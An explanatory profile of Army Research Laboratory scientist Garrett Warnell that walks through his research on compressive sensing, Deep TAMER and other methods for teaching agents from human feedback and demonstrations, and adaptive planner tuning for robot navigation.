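# Garrett Warnell: Army Research Laboratory scientist and UT Austin collaborator

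## How did Garrett Warnell get from computer vision to an Army post at UT Austin?

Garrett Warnell is a research scientist in artificial intelligence and robotics at the Army Research Laboratory (ARL), the US Army's corporate research laboratory and now part of its Combat Capabilities Development Command (DEVCOM). He is also a visiting researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, where he works with Peter Stone, a computer science professor who studies machine learning and robots. Most of Warnell's research is about how people can teach machines. Getting a robot to do something new usually takes an expert to write rules, tune settings or design a score for it to maximise. Warnell and his colleagues have built methods that let non-experts teach a robot by showing it what to do or telling it how well it is doing.

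An agent is a program or robot that observes its situation and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. In reinforcement learning, the agent finds a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. For example, a robot in a corridor might gain a point for reaching the far door and lose one for hitting a wall. People can instead teach the agent through demonstrations or evaluative feedback. A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, such as driving the robot down the corridor with a game controller. Evaluative feedback is a person's running judgement of the agent's behaviour, given as a number or as "good" or "bad". Someone who doesn't know how to drive the robot can still give this feedback.

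Warnell earned BS degrees in mathematics and computer engineering from Michigan State University in 2009, according to his UT Austin profile, *Garrett Warnell*. He then earned an MS (2013) and a PhD (2014) in electrical engineering at the University of Maryland, where his adviser was Rama Chellappa, a computer vision researcher.

### The dissertation

Warnell defended his dissertation, "Adaptive Sensing and Processing for Some Computer Vision Problems", on July 18, 2014. The abstract, in the University of Maryland's *Ph.D. Dissertation Defense* (2014), covers three problems in applying computer vision to unusual sensors.

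The first comes from radar. Some radars map terrain by comparing the phase of returning waves, but phase repeats with every cycle, so the instrument records the fraction of a cycle and not the number of whole cycles. Phase unwrapping recovers that number. The usual method adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Where the ground is steep or the signal noisy, some differences are off by a full cycle, and the total then depends on the route taken across the image. Warnell required the differences to sum to zero around any closed loop and assumed that only a few of them were wrong. His algorithm estimated the true phase and the errors together. He tested it on synthetic surfaces with a model of radar noise and compared it with other recent techniques.

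Another part of the dissertation deals with pan-tilt-zoom cameras, which stay in one place but can turn and magnify. A program can decide where to point such a camera by computing a saliency map, which scores how much each region of an image stands out. Warnell showed that processing each image separately often gives the same object different scores in different images, and that stitching the images into one mosaic also has drawbacks. He proposed "ray saliency", which gives a region the same score in every image that contains it, without a mosaic.

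The remaining part is about a camera that changes how much it measures. It uses compressive sensing, which reconstructs a signal from far fewer measurements than usual by assuming that most of its components are zero or nearly zero. An ordinary camera records one number per pixel, but a single-pixel camera uses an array of tiny mirrors to send a mixture of many pixels to one light detector, records the total, and repeats this with other mixtures. If **f** is the list of all N² pixel values, the camera records **ξ** = Φ**f**, where the matrix Φ has M rows and M is much smaller than N². Many images fit those totals, so the decoder picks the one whose pixel values have the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be an image with few nonzero pixels.

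A picture of a car park is full of nonzero pixels, but the people walking through it cover only a small part. The measurements are sums, so the operator can measure the empty scene in advance and subtract it, which leaves measurements of the people alone. The camera has to set the number of measurements before capturing the frame, but the number needed depends on how many pixels the people cover. Too few give a poor reconstruction, and extra ones add almost nothing. Most earlier work assumed a known upper limit.

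In *Adaptive-Rate Compressive Sensing Using Side Information*, Warnell, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2014) began by building a lookup table of the fewest measurements needed to reconstruct a foreground of each size. They filled it in by running many simulated reconstructions, because the theory they started from could guarantee a good reconstruction with any saving in measurements only if the foreground filled no more than about 0.11% of the image, and real scenes routinely exceed that limit.

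Their cross-validation method then runs as follows. Suppose the current estimate is 300 foreground pixels.

1. The system looks up the number of measurements for 300 pixels and takes them, along with a small fixed set of extra measurements that it keeps out of the reconstruction.
2. It reconstructs the foreground and keeps the 300 strongest pixels.
3. It calculates what the extra measurements should have been if that reconstruction were right, and compares them with the real ones.
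4. If a second person has just walked in, the two disagree badly, and the size of the disagreement indicates how many foreground pixels there really were. That number becomes the estimate for the next frame. If they agree, the system counts the foreground pixels in the reconstruction and uses that count, so the rate can come down again.

The other method puts an ordinary low-resolution camera next to the compressive one. Software tracks each object in the low-resolution video and uses the area of the box around the object to predict how much of the next frame will be foreground.

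The tests used three real videos from conventional cameras and simulated the compressive measurements in software. The benchmark was an "oracle" that always has the true number of foreground pixels, which is impossible in practice.

| Video | Measurements as a share of pixels: oracle | Cross-validation | Low-resolution tracking | Average error: oracle | Cross-validation | Low-resolution tracking |
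|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pedestrians, Maryland car park | 6.0% | 9.4% | 33.6% | 1.44 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Four pedestrians, public benchmark | 12.1% | 15.3% | 42.4% | 1.28 | 1.62 | 1.49 |
| Passing vehicles | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.3% | 1.66 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Cross-validation needed between a quarter and a little over half more measurements than the oracle, and its error was about a quarter higher. The tracking method used roughly three times as many measurements as cross-validation and was more accurate on only one of the three videos. Most of those measurements came from a second camera, whose pixels come to 25% of the full image. Tracking errors also jumped whenever an object was only partly in the frame, because the researchers required an object to be fully visible before tracking started. Tracking did adapt faster. Warnell and colleagues tested both methods on a repeated still image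 with 1,233 foreground pixels, starting from estimates of 0 and 2,500. Both methods found the right level, and tracking got there after a single frame.

They marked most of the tracks by hand, though using a simple automatic tracker instead barely changed the results on the vehicle video. They also chose one of the tracking method's settings separately for each video, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would work on a new scene without tuning.

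What this camera observes in one frame determines what it does in the next, which is part of the definition of an agent, even though no one teaches it and it has no reward.

### First papers for the Army

The public record does not give the date Warnell joined ARL. His compressive sensing paper of January 2014 lists only a University of Maryland affiliation. The earliest dated evidence of him at ARL, in Adelphi, Maryland, is a set of slides for a robotics conference in Hamburg on September 30, 2015 (Koppel, Warnell and colleagues (2015), in *D4L*). He therefore started between those dates, most likely after his defence in July 2014. His co-authors on the slides were Ethan Stump, also of ARL, and Alec Koppel and Alejandro Ribeiro of the University of Pennsylvania.

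The talk was about teams of mobile robots that must interpret what they see in unfamiliar places, with little prior knowledge and no outside source of information. The proposed tool was dictionary learning, in which a program learns a set of building blocks from data and describes each new image as a combination of them. *D4L* (Koppel, Warnell and colleagues, 2016) covers the case in which a network of agents learns a common dictionary while data keep arriving. The agents here are robots that learn to recognise things, and the method does not choose their actions.

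Later in 2016 the same four turned to kernel methods. A kernel κ measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts by comparing a new input *x* with stored examples:

f(x) = w₁κ(x₁, x) + w₂κ(x₂, x) + … + w_Nκ(x_N, x)

This can fit very complicated relationships, but every new example adds a term, so memory use keeps growing on a continuous stream of data. In *Parsimonious Online Learning with Kernels via Sparse Projections in Function Space* (2016), Koppel, Warnell and colleagues added a pruning step. After each example, the algorithm adjusts the function to reduce its error, then searches for a smaller set of stored examples that reproduces the new function to within a fixed tolerance. They tied the tolerance to the size of the adjustment so that pruning could not undo the learning, and proved that under certain conditions the function converges to the best one while the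 memory stays finite. They reported a good tradeoff between accuracy and memory in tests on synthetic data, handwritten digits and photographs of textures. They also suggested that kernel methods could be a more interpretable alternative to neural networks.

All of that is supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer. The change came with Koppel, Warnell and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking Bellman's Curse of Dimensionality*, first posted in September 2017, which added Stone as a co-author and applied the pruned kernels to reinforcement learning. The task was policy evaluation: given a fixed policy, work out how much reward the agent can expect from each starting situation. That expected total is the value V, and it obeys the Bellman equation,

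V(x) = E[r + γV(y)]

In this equation, *x* is the current situation, *r* the immediate reward, *y* the situation that follows, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over what might happen next. If *x* can vary continuously, as a robot's position does, the equation has infinitely many unknowns. Koppel and colleagues wrote V as a weighted sum of kernels and learned it one step at a time. After each step, the algorithm computes the temporal difference, r + γV(y) − V(x), which measures how much better or worse things went than estimated. It keeps a running average of these differences, because using only the latest one would bias the correction, then corrects V and prunes the stored examples as before. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the method reached lower error faster than existing approaches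 and used a fraction of the memory.

Warnell's move towards learning agents was gradual in its mathematics. The idea that a few components can stand in for many runs from the dissertation through the dictionaries and the pruned kernels to the value function, and the applications shift a little each time from seeing towards acting. His interest in people as teachers appears quite suddenly, and at the same time as Stone. None of these papers has a human teacher. *User:Warnellg*, an undated profile on the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics, doesn't mention one either; in it, Warnell described his focus as efficient sensing, online machine learning and "adaptive robotics". Yet in February 2018, five months after the reinforcement learning paper, he presented Deep TAMER, a method for training an agent from a person's critique, which extended an earlier method by Stone and a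 former student.

### The post in Austin

The job that brought the two men together grew out of ARL's Open Campus initiative, which places Army scientists at universities. Its branch for Texas and the surrounding states is ARL South. Maupin (2019), in *US Army Combat Capabilities Development Command Army Research Laboratory South Research Summaries*, dated the branch's start to April 2017 and reported that it had grown from two researchers to more than 100, embedded in 13 organisations. Conant (2017), in the Army news story *Army laboratory continues expansion*, instead put the founding in 2016, at UT Austin's J.J. Pickle Research Center. One date may refer to setting up the site and the other to the formal opening. April 2017 is the safer date because Heidi Maupin was the regional director and repeated it in later editions.

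The date of Warnell's own move is less clear. His September 2017 paper with Stone still gives his address as Adelphi, but by February 2018 Stone was describing him as someone who "has been embedded in my lab" (Conant, 2018, *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*). He probably arrived between ARL South's opening in 2017 and that February, though the sources don't establish the month. Addresses on papers often lag behind a move, so the Adelphi address doesn't rule out an arrival before September 2017.

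His project in Austin is called "Human-in-the-Loop Autonomy". Maupin listed Warnell as the on-site Army researcher, Stone as the faculty contact, and the Army's next generation of combat vehicles as the intended use. The project covers human input in the form of videos of people doing a task, remote-control driving, and feedback. It includes ways for a person and an agent to share control of a vehicle, and algorithms that let "non-expert humans" teach new behaviours. One strand aims to build agents that learn directly from videos like those on YouTube. In 2019 the laboratory rated the work at technology readiness level 2, a concept being developed towards a first proof, and expected it to take four years to reach level 6, a prototype tested in realistic conditions.

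Two later editions under the same title, Maupin (2021) and Maupin (2022), still list Warnell as on site with Stone. They are good evidence that the post continued, but they reveal little about progress because the project description barely changes and they no longer include readiness ratings. The 2022 edition adds a second project, on how groups of agents coordinate, for Warnell with Stone and three Army colleagues.

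In 2018 Stone said the arrangement allowed "a much more rapid and deeper exchange of ideas" than working at a distance. In Army Research Laboratory's *Soldiers could teach future robots how to outperform humans* (2020), he described Warnell as embedded at the university full-time, and said this helped the group find problems that were both scientifically new and immediately useful to the Army. Stone benefits from the arrangement and made these remarks for press offices, and nobody has measured what the embedding adds. But his remarks fit the duties described in UT Austin's *UT Leads Defense Research in Robotics*. Warnell designs algorithms, debugs code, plans experiments and meets with students, which is much more than a sponsor's liaison would normally do.

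His UT Austin profile lists both posts. The profile is undated, but the newest paper it lists is from 2025, so he probably still held both that year. There is no sign of a change since then, but also no direct confirmation that he still holds them in late 2026.

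## How do his methods teach machines from human feedback and from watching people?

Stone and his student W. Bradley Knox introduced the method behind Deep TAMER in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009). They called it TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The agent treats each press as a sample of a function H(s, a), the trainer's opinion of taking action *a* in situation *s*. It fits an estimate Ĥ to those samples and at each step takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.

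A reinforcement learning agent has to add up future rewards, because a move's benefits may come much later. A TAMER agent considers only the feedback from the trainer's next key press, on the assumption that the trainer has already thought about the consequences. Someone who sees a Tetris piece land badly can object long before the board fills up. The agent doesn't learn from moments when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may not be watching anymore.

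Nine people trained Tetris agents this way. By their third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The closest comparable learning program cleared 5 at that stage and took 120 games to reach 50. Programs that could practise for thousands of games eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so TAMER's advantage was learning speed. Results in Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, were similar but less dramatic. The TAMER agents led for the first five attempts, and then a well-tuned reinforcement learner caught up. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

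These agents used a linear model, which takes a weighted sum of hand-designed features of the situation. That works if an expert has chosen good features, but not on raw pixels, because a single pixel means little on its own.

### Deep TAMER

*Deep TAMER* (2018) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn directly from the screen. Warnell wrote it with Stone and two Army colleagues, Nicholas Waytowich and Vernon Lawhern. Deep networks usually need enormous numbers of examples, but a person supplies only about a thousand pieces of feedback in 15 minutes, so most of the method is designed to get more out of each piece.

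The network learns by reducing a weighted squared loss:

ℓ = w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Here *h* is the feedback and *w* is the probability that the trainer meant it for that moment. The weight is needed because the game runs at about 20 frames per second and nobody can react to a single frame. Warnell and colleagues assumed that feedback refers to something that happened 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. The range is 3.8 seconds long, so a moment inside it gets a weight equal to its length in seconds divided by 3.8.

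If a state lasts from 10.00 to 10.05 seconds and the trainer presses a key at 11 seconds, the state happened 0.95 to 1.00 seconds before the press, and its weight is 0.05/3.8, or about 0.013. If the press comes at 15 seconds, the state is almost 5 seconds old and its weight is zero. Each press therefore applies to about 76 frames, most of which the trainer had no opinion about, so the method needs many presses to average out the mistakes.

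The original TAMER also spread credit over recent frames, but it compared *h* with the weighted sum of its predictions for the whole window. Deep TAMER compares *h* with each prediction separately. Warnell and colleagues hypothesized that this was closer to what trainers mean.

The second device is an image encoder that the researchers train before the session. The agent's input is the last two screens, each 160 × 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in total. The researchers collect screens from an agent that plays at random and train two networks jointly on them. One compresses the 51,200 numbers to 100, and the other is trained to rebuild the screens from those 100. If the rebuilt screens look right, the 100 numbers must hold most of the information. The researchers then freeze the first network and drop the second. The agent only has to learn a much smaller network from the trainer's feedback.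 This network has two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions.

Finally, the agent keeps all past feedback in a replay buffer, along with the frames each piece might refer to. It learns from new feedback immediately, and every 10 frames it also learns from a random sample of the stored feedback. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 frames, so in 100 frames the network received about four updates from new feedback and ten from stored feedback.

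### The Bowling experiment

The test was the Atari game Bowling. The player moves up or down to line up a shot, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. Reinforcement learning programs had done badly at it, probably because the score changes rarely.

Nine people each trained a Deep TAMER agent for 15 minutes, and each also played two games to set a human score. Another five people used the original TAMER, although the caption to the results graph lists nine trainers for both methods. Warnell and colleagues also ran Double DQN and A3C, two leading reinforcement learning methods of the time, which learned from the game score alone.

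The average Deep TAMER agent passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes. After 15 minutes it passed the score of a professional game tester, whose results researchers used as an expert benchmark. Six of the nine agents beat their own trainer, and the other three roughly matched theirs. The original TAMER learned nothing useful in that time, and both reinforcement learning methods scored lower than Deep TAMER despite far more practice. The main claim, repeated in the published version's abstract, is that 15 minutes of feedback produced an agent better than humans at Bowling.

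The agent can outplay its trainer this way because judging a shot is easier than making one. Anyone can see whether the pins fell, and the agent doesn't have a person's unsteady timing.

The evidence is still limited to one game and nine trainers. Warnell and colleagues also didn't test the encoder and the replay buffer separately. The original TAMER failed with a linear model on raw pixels, so a linear model on the 100 encoded numbers might have done quite well. Bowling also suits the encoder, because even a random player sees most of the game's possible screens. In a game with later levels, a random player would never reach them, so the encoder would have no examples of those levels to learn from.

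Deep TAMER's Bowling result is no longer a record. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Bowling, without any human feedback. But Agent57 needed billions of frames of play and Deep TAMER needed 15 minutes, so the earlier result still matters for showing how much a person can teach in a short time.

Warnell and colleagues made a similar point about their closest rival, a 2017 method in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. That method needs a simulator running in the background and about 10 million steps of practice, which takes powerful hardware and is hard to arrange for a physical robot. Deep TAMER learns live on an ordinary laptop. Warnell and colleagues put the practice at "just a few thousand time steps", but 15 minutes at 20 frames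 per second is closer to 18,000, which is still more than 500 times fewer than the rival method needs.

Deep TAMER's trainer has to watch the whole session. The rival method has an advantage here, because its comparisons can cover as little as 1% of the agent's actions, according to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey by Ruohan Zhang, Faraz Torabi, Warnell and Stone.

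### Does feedback depend on what the agent already does?

TAMER and Deep TAMER both assume that the trainer has a fixed opinion of each action in each situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and found it false.

The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. Each participant saw the dog behave badly, acceptably or well for two rounds. In the third round, the dog took the same acceptable but roundabout route for everyone. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of that route averaged +9.8 among people who had seen the dog behave badly, −18.3 among those who had seen it behave acceptably, and −10.8 among those who had seen it behave well. The step was identical each time, so people were judging it against what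 they had come to expect.

MacGlashan and colleagues argued that this is a sensible way to teach, and designed an algorithm called COACH to take advantage of it. COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V is the total reward the agent can expect from its usual behaviour, and Q is the total if it takes action *a* first. The advantage is positive when an action improves on the agent's habits. As the action becomes a habit, the advantage shrinks to zero, just as a trainer stops praising a dog for something it now does every time.

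They also compared the two methods on a small wheeled robot. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. One was to go back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, but the robot forgot some of what it had learned about the ball after learning about the cylinder. For the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole sequence, but TAMER can't apply a reward to a long run of past actions. In a further test, praise made the robot unlearn a behaviour under TAMER. For example, a trainer might reward the robot for staying still with ten quick presses, so that TAMER predicts a reward of 10 for staying, and then reward it with five for moving forward in a different situation. Later the robot stays still when it should, and the trainer gives a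 single press. TAMER treats this as a value of 1 for staying and lowers its estimate, so the robot drives off. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise makes an action more likely.

The robot results are weaker evidence than the dog experiment because the only trainer was one of the authors and knew how COACH worked. They also used the original TAMER, which has no replay buffer. A buffer should reduce forgetting, since the agent keeps training on old feedback, but it could make changing standards a bigger problem. Deep TAMER keeps all feedback, so praise for a mediocre shot in the second minute is still in the training data in the fourteenth, when the trainer expects better.

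Knox and Stone had partly anticipated the objection. In 2009 they called the trainer's feedback "a moving target", guessed that people raise their standards as the agent improves, and recommended learning algorithms that can adjust. They hadn't tested the idea. The Deep TAMER paper doesn't cite the dog experiment.

The closest Warnell has come to replying is the 2021 survey, in which Ruohan Zhang and colleagues mostly accept the point. They classed TAMER as "policy-independent" and COACH as "policy-dependent", and reported that each algorithm's success depends on whether the real feedback matches its assumption. That match can vary with the task, the trainer and the instructions. Some trainers mostly reward, while others mostly punish. In one study, researchers changed what a trainer's silence meant by changing the trainer's instructions. Zhang and colleagues propose agents that work out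 which kind of feedback they are getting and adapt to it.

The objection seems right about how people give feedback, but it doesn't invalidate the Bowling result, where the agents learned well even if the assumption was wrong. The objection matters more for longer training, or for tasks built up from several lessons. More recent work has accepted the basic criticism. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the field's central theoretical contribution is recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

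### Real-time feedback since 2024

Deep TAMER has become a standard baseline. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), a Duke University team that included Waytowich, complained in *GUIDE* that most studies of live feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often the designers themselves, and listed Deep TAMER among the small studies. For their own study, they recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the algorithms or tasks.

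They first had to modify Deep TAMER, which picks an action by comparing the predicted feedback for every option. That is impossible when the options are continuous, such as steering angles. Their version adds a second network that learns to propose the action with the highest predicted feedback. *CREW* (2024) describes a study of similar size, in which 50 people each spent about 30 minutes guiding agents with this version.

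GUIDE differs from Deep TAMER in three ways. Trainers hover a mouse over a scale to give graded feedback continuously. The agent adds this feedback to the task's own reward, which Deep TAMER doesn't use. Another network learns to imitate the trainer's feedback and supplies it after the person stops. With 10 minutes of human feedback, GUIDE raised success rates by up to 30% over the same reinforcement learning method without that feedback. One of its three tasks is a modified Bowling in which the agent makes one three-part decision per roll, so its scores can't be compared with Deep TAMER's 2018 Bowling scores.

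The larger sample revealed that some people are much better trainers than others. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) reports that GUIDE's agents did much better when their trainers had scored higher on certain cognitive tests. It also assumes that a trainer's standards change during a session, so it converts live ratings into comparisons between moments close together in time, when those standards were probably about the same. This brings live feedback closer to the approach of Christiano and colleagues, but with comparisons derived from ratings instead of paired clips.

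Warnell has also applied evaluative feedback to a navigating robot, in a method called APPLE.

### Learning from demonstrations without actions

The 2021 survey covers five kinds of human guidance: evaluative feedback, preferences between behaviours, high-level goals, attention (such as where a person is looking), and demonstrations that don't include the demonstrator's actions. Learning from such demonstrations is called imitation from observation, Warnell's other main line of work with Stone.

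A video of someone driving shows where the car goes, but not how far the driver turned the wheel or pressed the pedal. Behavioural cloning, the usual way to copy a demonstration, trains a policy on pairs of situations and actions, so it can't use most of the video on the internet. In *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) proposed BCO, a four-step method that fills in the missing actions.

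1. Before it sees any demonstration, the agent acts at random and records each action with the situations before and after it.
2. From these records it learns an inverse dynamics model, P(a | s, s′), which gives the probability that action *a* caused the change from situation *s* to situation *s′*.
3. When a demonstration arrives, the agent applies the model to each pair of consecutive situations and takes the most likely action as the one the demonstrator used.
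4. It then runs ordinary behavioural cloning on the demonstrated situations and the inferred actions.

The model uses only information about the agent's own body, such as the position of a robot arm but not of its target. The agent can therefore learn once how its body responds and reuse that knowledge for different tasks. It also needs no further practice after the demonstration, which matters if practicing means driving on a public road.

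Torabi and colleagues tested BCO on four simulated tasks, averaging the results of 20 runs of each experiment. They compared it with three methods that were given the demonstrator's actions, including GAIL, the leading method at the time.

| Task | Random steps before the demonstration | Result for BCO |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 1,000 | Matched the demonstrator, as did every other method |
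| Mountain Car | 2,000 | Worse than the other methods |
| Reacher: move an arm's fingertip to a target | 5,000 | Much better than GAIL when there were few demonstrations |
| Ant: make a simulated ant run fast | 500,000 | Almost as good as GAIL |

GAIL and one of the other methods needed at least 40 times as many steps to reach the same performance. If the agent can practice after the demonstration, it can try out its new policy, use the results to improve the inverse model, and infer the actions again. This improves performance but gives up some of the speed. With ten demonstrations on Ant, the version with the least practice took an average of 940,000 extra steps, and the one with the most took 5 million.

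The demonstrators in these experiments were programs trained by reinforcement learning, not people, and the simulator gave the learner exact positions and speeds. Learning from real video also requires interpreting the images, which are often filmed from a different camera angle and show a human body instead of a robot's. The 2021 survey separates this problem, perception, from control, and BCO addresses only control.

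Other researchers have built on the inverse model. *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (2020) modifies both of BCO's components, and *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) describes later methods that combine inverse models with reinforcement learning. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), a survey by Warnell and his BCO coauthors, mentions one such method that uses an occasional reward to refine what the inverse model has learned.

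BCO also inherits a weakness from behavioural cloning. A small mistake puts the agent in a situation that the demonstrator never faced, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and the errors build up. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, took a different approach that does without the inverse model. Their method, GAIfO, trains two networks against each other. A discriminator D looks at a change from *s* to *s′* and estimates whether it came from the learner or the demonstrator, and the policy π tries to fool it:

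min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, s′)] + E_demonstrator[log(1 − D(s, s′))]

D is near 1 for changes that look like the agent's and near 0 for changes that look like the demonstrator's. The agent receives a reward of −log D, which is highest when its movements look like the demonstrator's. Because it practises throughout, it encounters its own mistakes and learns to recover from them.

BCO and GAIfO both did very well when the task was only to keep a double pendulum upright. BCO did poorly when the agent had to swing a pendulum up from below, which takes several correct actions in a row, and when a simulated body had to hop or walk. Torabi and colleagues suspected that errors were building up, since the walkers seemed to go wrong early and never learned to walk. GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL in these tasks, without seeing any actions.

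They also tested GAIfO on demonstrations made of raw images, and it again beat BCO by a wide margin. It fell short of the demonstrator, which had learned from exact measurements, but it matched an agent that learned from images with access to the true reward. This suggests that the shortfall came from the images and not from the missing actions. The recordings still showed a simulated body identical to the learner's, so they were very different from YouTube videos.

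GAIfO has to practise after every new demonstration, a disadvantage BCO was designed to avoid. *Sample-efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), a follow-up from Stone's laboratory, the Learning Agents Research Group, addressed the amount of practice.

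## How was learning from people applied to robot navigation?

Most of the learners in those experiments controlled game characters or simulated bodies. On real robots, Warnell and his colleagues mainly applied human teaching to navigation. Their best-known method keeps the conventional navigation software and uses human teaching only to adjust its settings.

In a conventional navigation system, a global planner finds a rough route on a map, and a local planner turns that route into motor commands. One common local planner, the dynamic window approach (DWA), tries many combinations of forward speed and turning rate, predicts where each would take the robot, and picks the one with the best score. Its adjustable settings, called planner parameters, include the maximum speed, the number of combinations to try, the safety margin around obstacles, and how much the score depends on staying close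 to the route.

No planner settings work well everywhere. A robot in an open hall can go fast and needs to consider only a few options, but the same settings may get it stuck between boxes. An expert therefore has to retune the planner for each new place. At UT Austin, roboticists spent several days tuning one indoor robot by trial and error to get it to drive fairly straight.

Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning (APPL) automates the tuning. It treats the planner as a function

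a = G(x; θ)

where *x* is the robot's situation, including its sensor readings and goal, θ is the group of settings, and *a* is the command. APPL keeps G and learns a policy for choosing θ as the robot moves. In the general form that the group set out in *APPL* (2021), the policy also takes the previous settings into account. The learner doesn't need to know how G works inside, so the same method can tune different planners.

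### APPLD: learning from one drive

The first version, APPLD (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2020), learns from a demonstration. The researchers tested it on a Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second. They built a maze with four parts: a path between curved walls, a field of obstacles, a narrow corridor and an open space. One of the researchers drove the robot through it once with an Xbox controller, in 52 seconds. The driver had experience with video games but didn't know how the planner worked.

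APPLD first uses an algorithm to divide the drive into segments wherever the pattern of laser scans and driver commands changes. At the corridor, for example, the walls are closer together and the driver slows down. The algorithm found four segments, one for each part of the maze, though no one had specified the number in advance.

APPLD then fits settings to each segment. For the corridor, a program feeds the recorded laser scans to the planner with trial settings and compares the planner's commands with the driver's. It looks for the settings that minimise the total squared difference:

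θ* = argmin over θ of Σ ‖a − G(x; θ)‖²

Here *a* is the driver's command in situation *x*, and the sum covers every recorded moment in the corridor. The program can't compute from the planner's internals which way to adjust the settings, so it tries a batch of settings, uses the best ones to generate another batch, and repeats. The search took about eight hours on a laptop.

The corridor settings cut the maximum speed from the default 0.50 metres per second to 0.25 and raised the number of turning rates the planner tries from 20 to 59. Few commands avoid both walls in a tight space, so the planner has to check many to find one, and the robot has to go slowly enough for its computer to keep up. In the open space, the maximum speed rose to 1.59 metres per second.

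Finally, APPLD trains a small neural network to recognise which segment a laser scan came from. While driving, the robot classifies each new scan and uses the settings for the most common segment among the last few scans, so a single odd reading doesn't change the settings.

Xiao and colleagues ran ten trials of each system in each part of the maze and counted every failed trial as 60 seconds. They also tested a version that fitted one group of settings to the whole drive.

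| Part of the maze | Human driver, one drive | Default settings | One learned group of settings | APPLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved walls | 12.1 s | 30.2 s | 55.1 s (9 failures) | 9.4 s |
| Obstacle field | 9.0 s | 12.3 s | 60.0 s (10 failures) | 7.7 s |
| Narrow corridor | 24.1 s | 49.5 s (8 failures) | 60.0 s (10 failures) | 19.1 s |
| Open space | 7.3 s | 15.1 s | 15.1 s | 7.2 s |

APPLD never failed, and switching between settings was essential to its success. With the default settings, the robot usually got stuck in the corridor and then hit something while trying to free itself. The single learned group of settings did even worse, because it combined a high maximum speed with only three turning rates.

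APPLD averaged 43 seconds for the whole route, 9 seconds faster than the driver it had learned from. It can be faster than the driver because it copies the driver's general style and leaves the steering to the planner. The driver sometimes stopped and started or overshot, while the planner moved more smoothly.

These results come from the same maze as the demonstration, and the comparison was with the manufacturer's defaults, not an expert's settings. Xiao and colleagues compared APPLD with experts' settings on a second robot, the indoor BWIBot, which had taken several days to tune. The BWIBot uses a different local planner, and APPLD worked with it unmodified. After a 17-second drive down a hallway and two hours of computation, APPLD's settings matched the driver's commands more closely than the experts' did, with an average error of 0.067 against 0.094. That test favours APPLD because it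 had fitted its settings to the same drive. Xiao and colleagues also judged that the robot drove better with APPLD's settings but gave no measurements, so the improvement in driving is less clear than the saving in expert time.

Xu, Dhamankar and colleagues (2020) wrote in *APPLR* that learning from a demonstration ties the robot to the place where the demonstration was recorded and can limit the robot to the demonstrator's level of skill. *APPLR* instead uses reinforcement learning in many simulated environments, without a human teacher. Another of the group's versions, APPLI, learns from a person who takes control only when the robot is doing badly.

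### APPLE: feedback instead of driving

Some people are unwilling to drive a robot because they might crash it, but they can see when it is stuck or needlessly slow. *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses evaluative feedback from such people. It works like TAMER, except that the robot chooses a group of settings instead of an action.

In the physical test, one of the researchers followed a Jackal through an obstacle course for about 30 minutes and pressed a button when it drove badly. The system treated the absence of a press as approval, whereas TAMER learns nothing when a person gives no feedback. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was unusual but found that it worked well here. The robot chose between the default settings and four groups of settings that APPLI had already learned.

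Over five runs on the training course, the average time was 143 seconds with the default settings, 80 with APPLI and 75 with APPLE. On a new course, the times were 151, 86 and 84 seconds. The gap between APPLI and APPLE on the new course is smaller than the variation between APPLE's runs, so it may be due to chance.

Most of the improvement over the default therefore came from settings that people had produced earlier by taking control of the robot. APPLE makes it easier to choose among settings, but Wang and colleagues reported that it usually can't learn without a reasonably good collection of them to start from. They suggested that rough hand-tuning could provide one.

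The group also ran a much larger test in simulation, with 250 training courses and 50 new ones. Instead of a person, a formula that rewarded speed towards the goal supplied 2.5 million pieces of feedback. APPLE outperformed both the default settings and APPLI, and three levels of feedback worked much better than two. Neither test involved an ordinary user. Wang and colleagues left it to future work to study people with different levels of expertise, so the claim that non-experts can train a robot this way is plausible but untested.

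### Is it better to learn the whole system?

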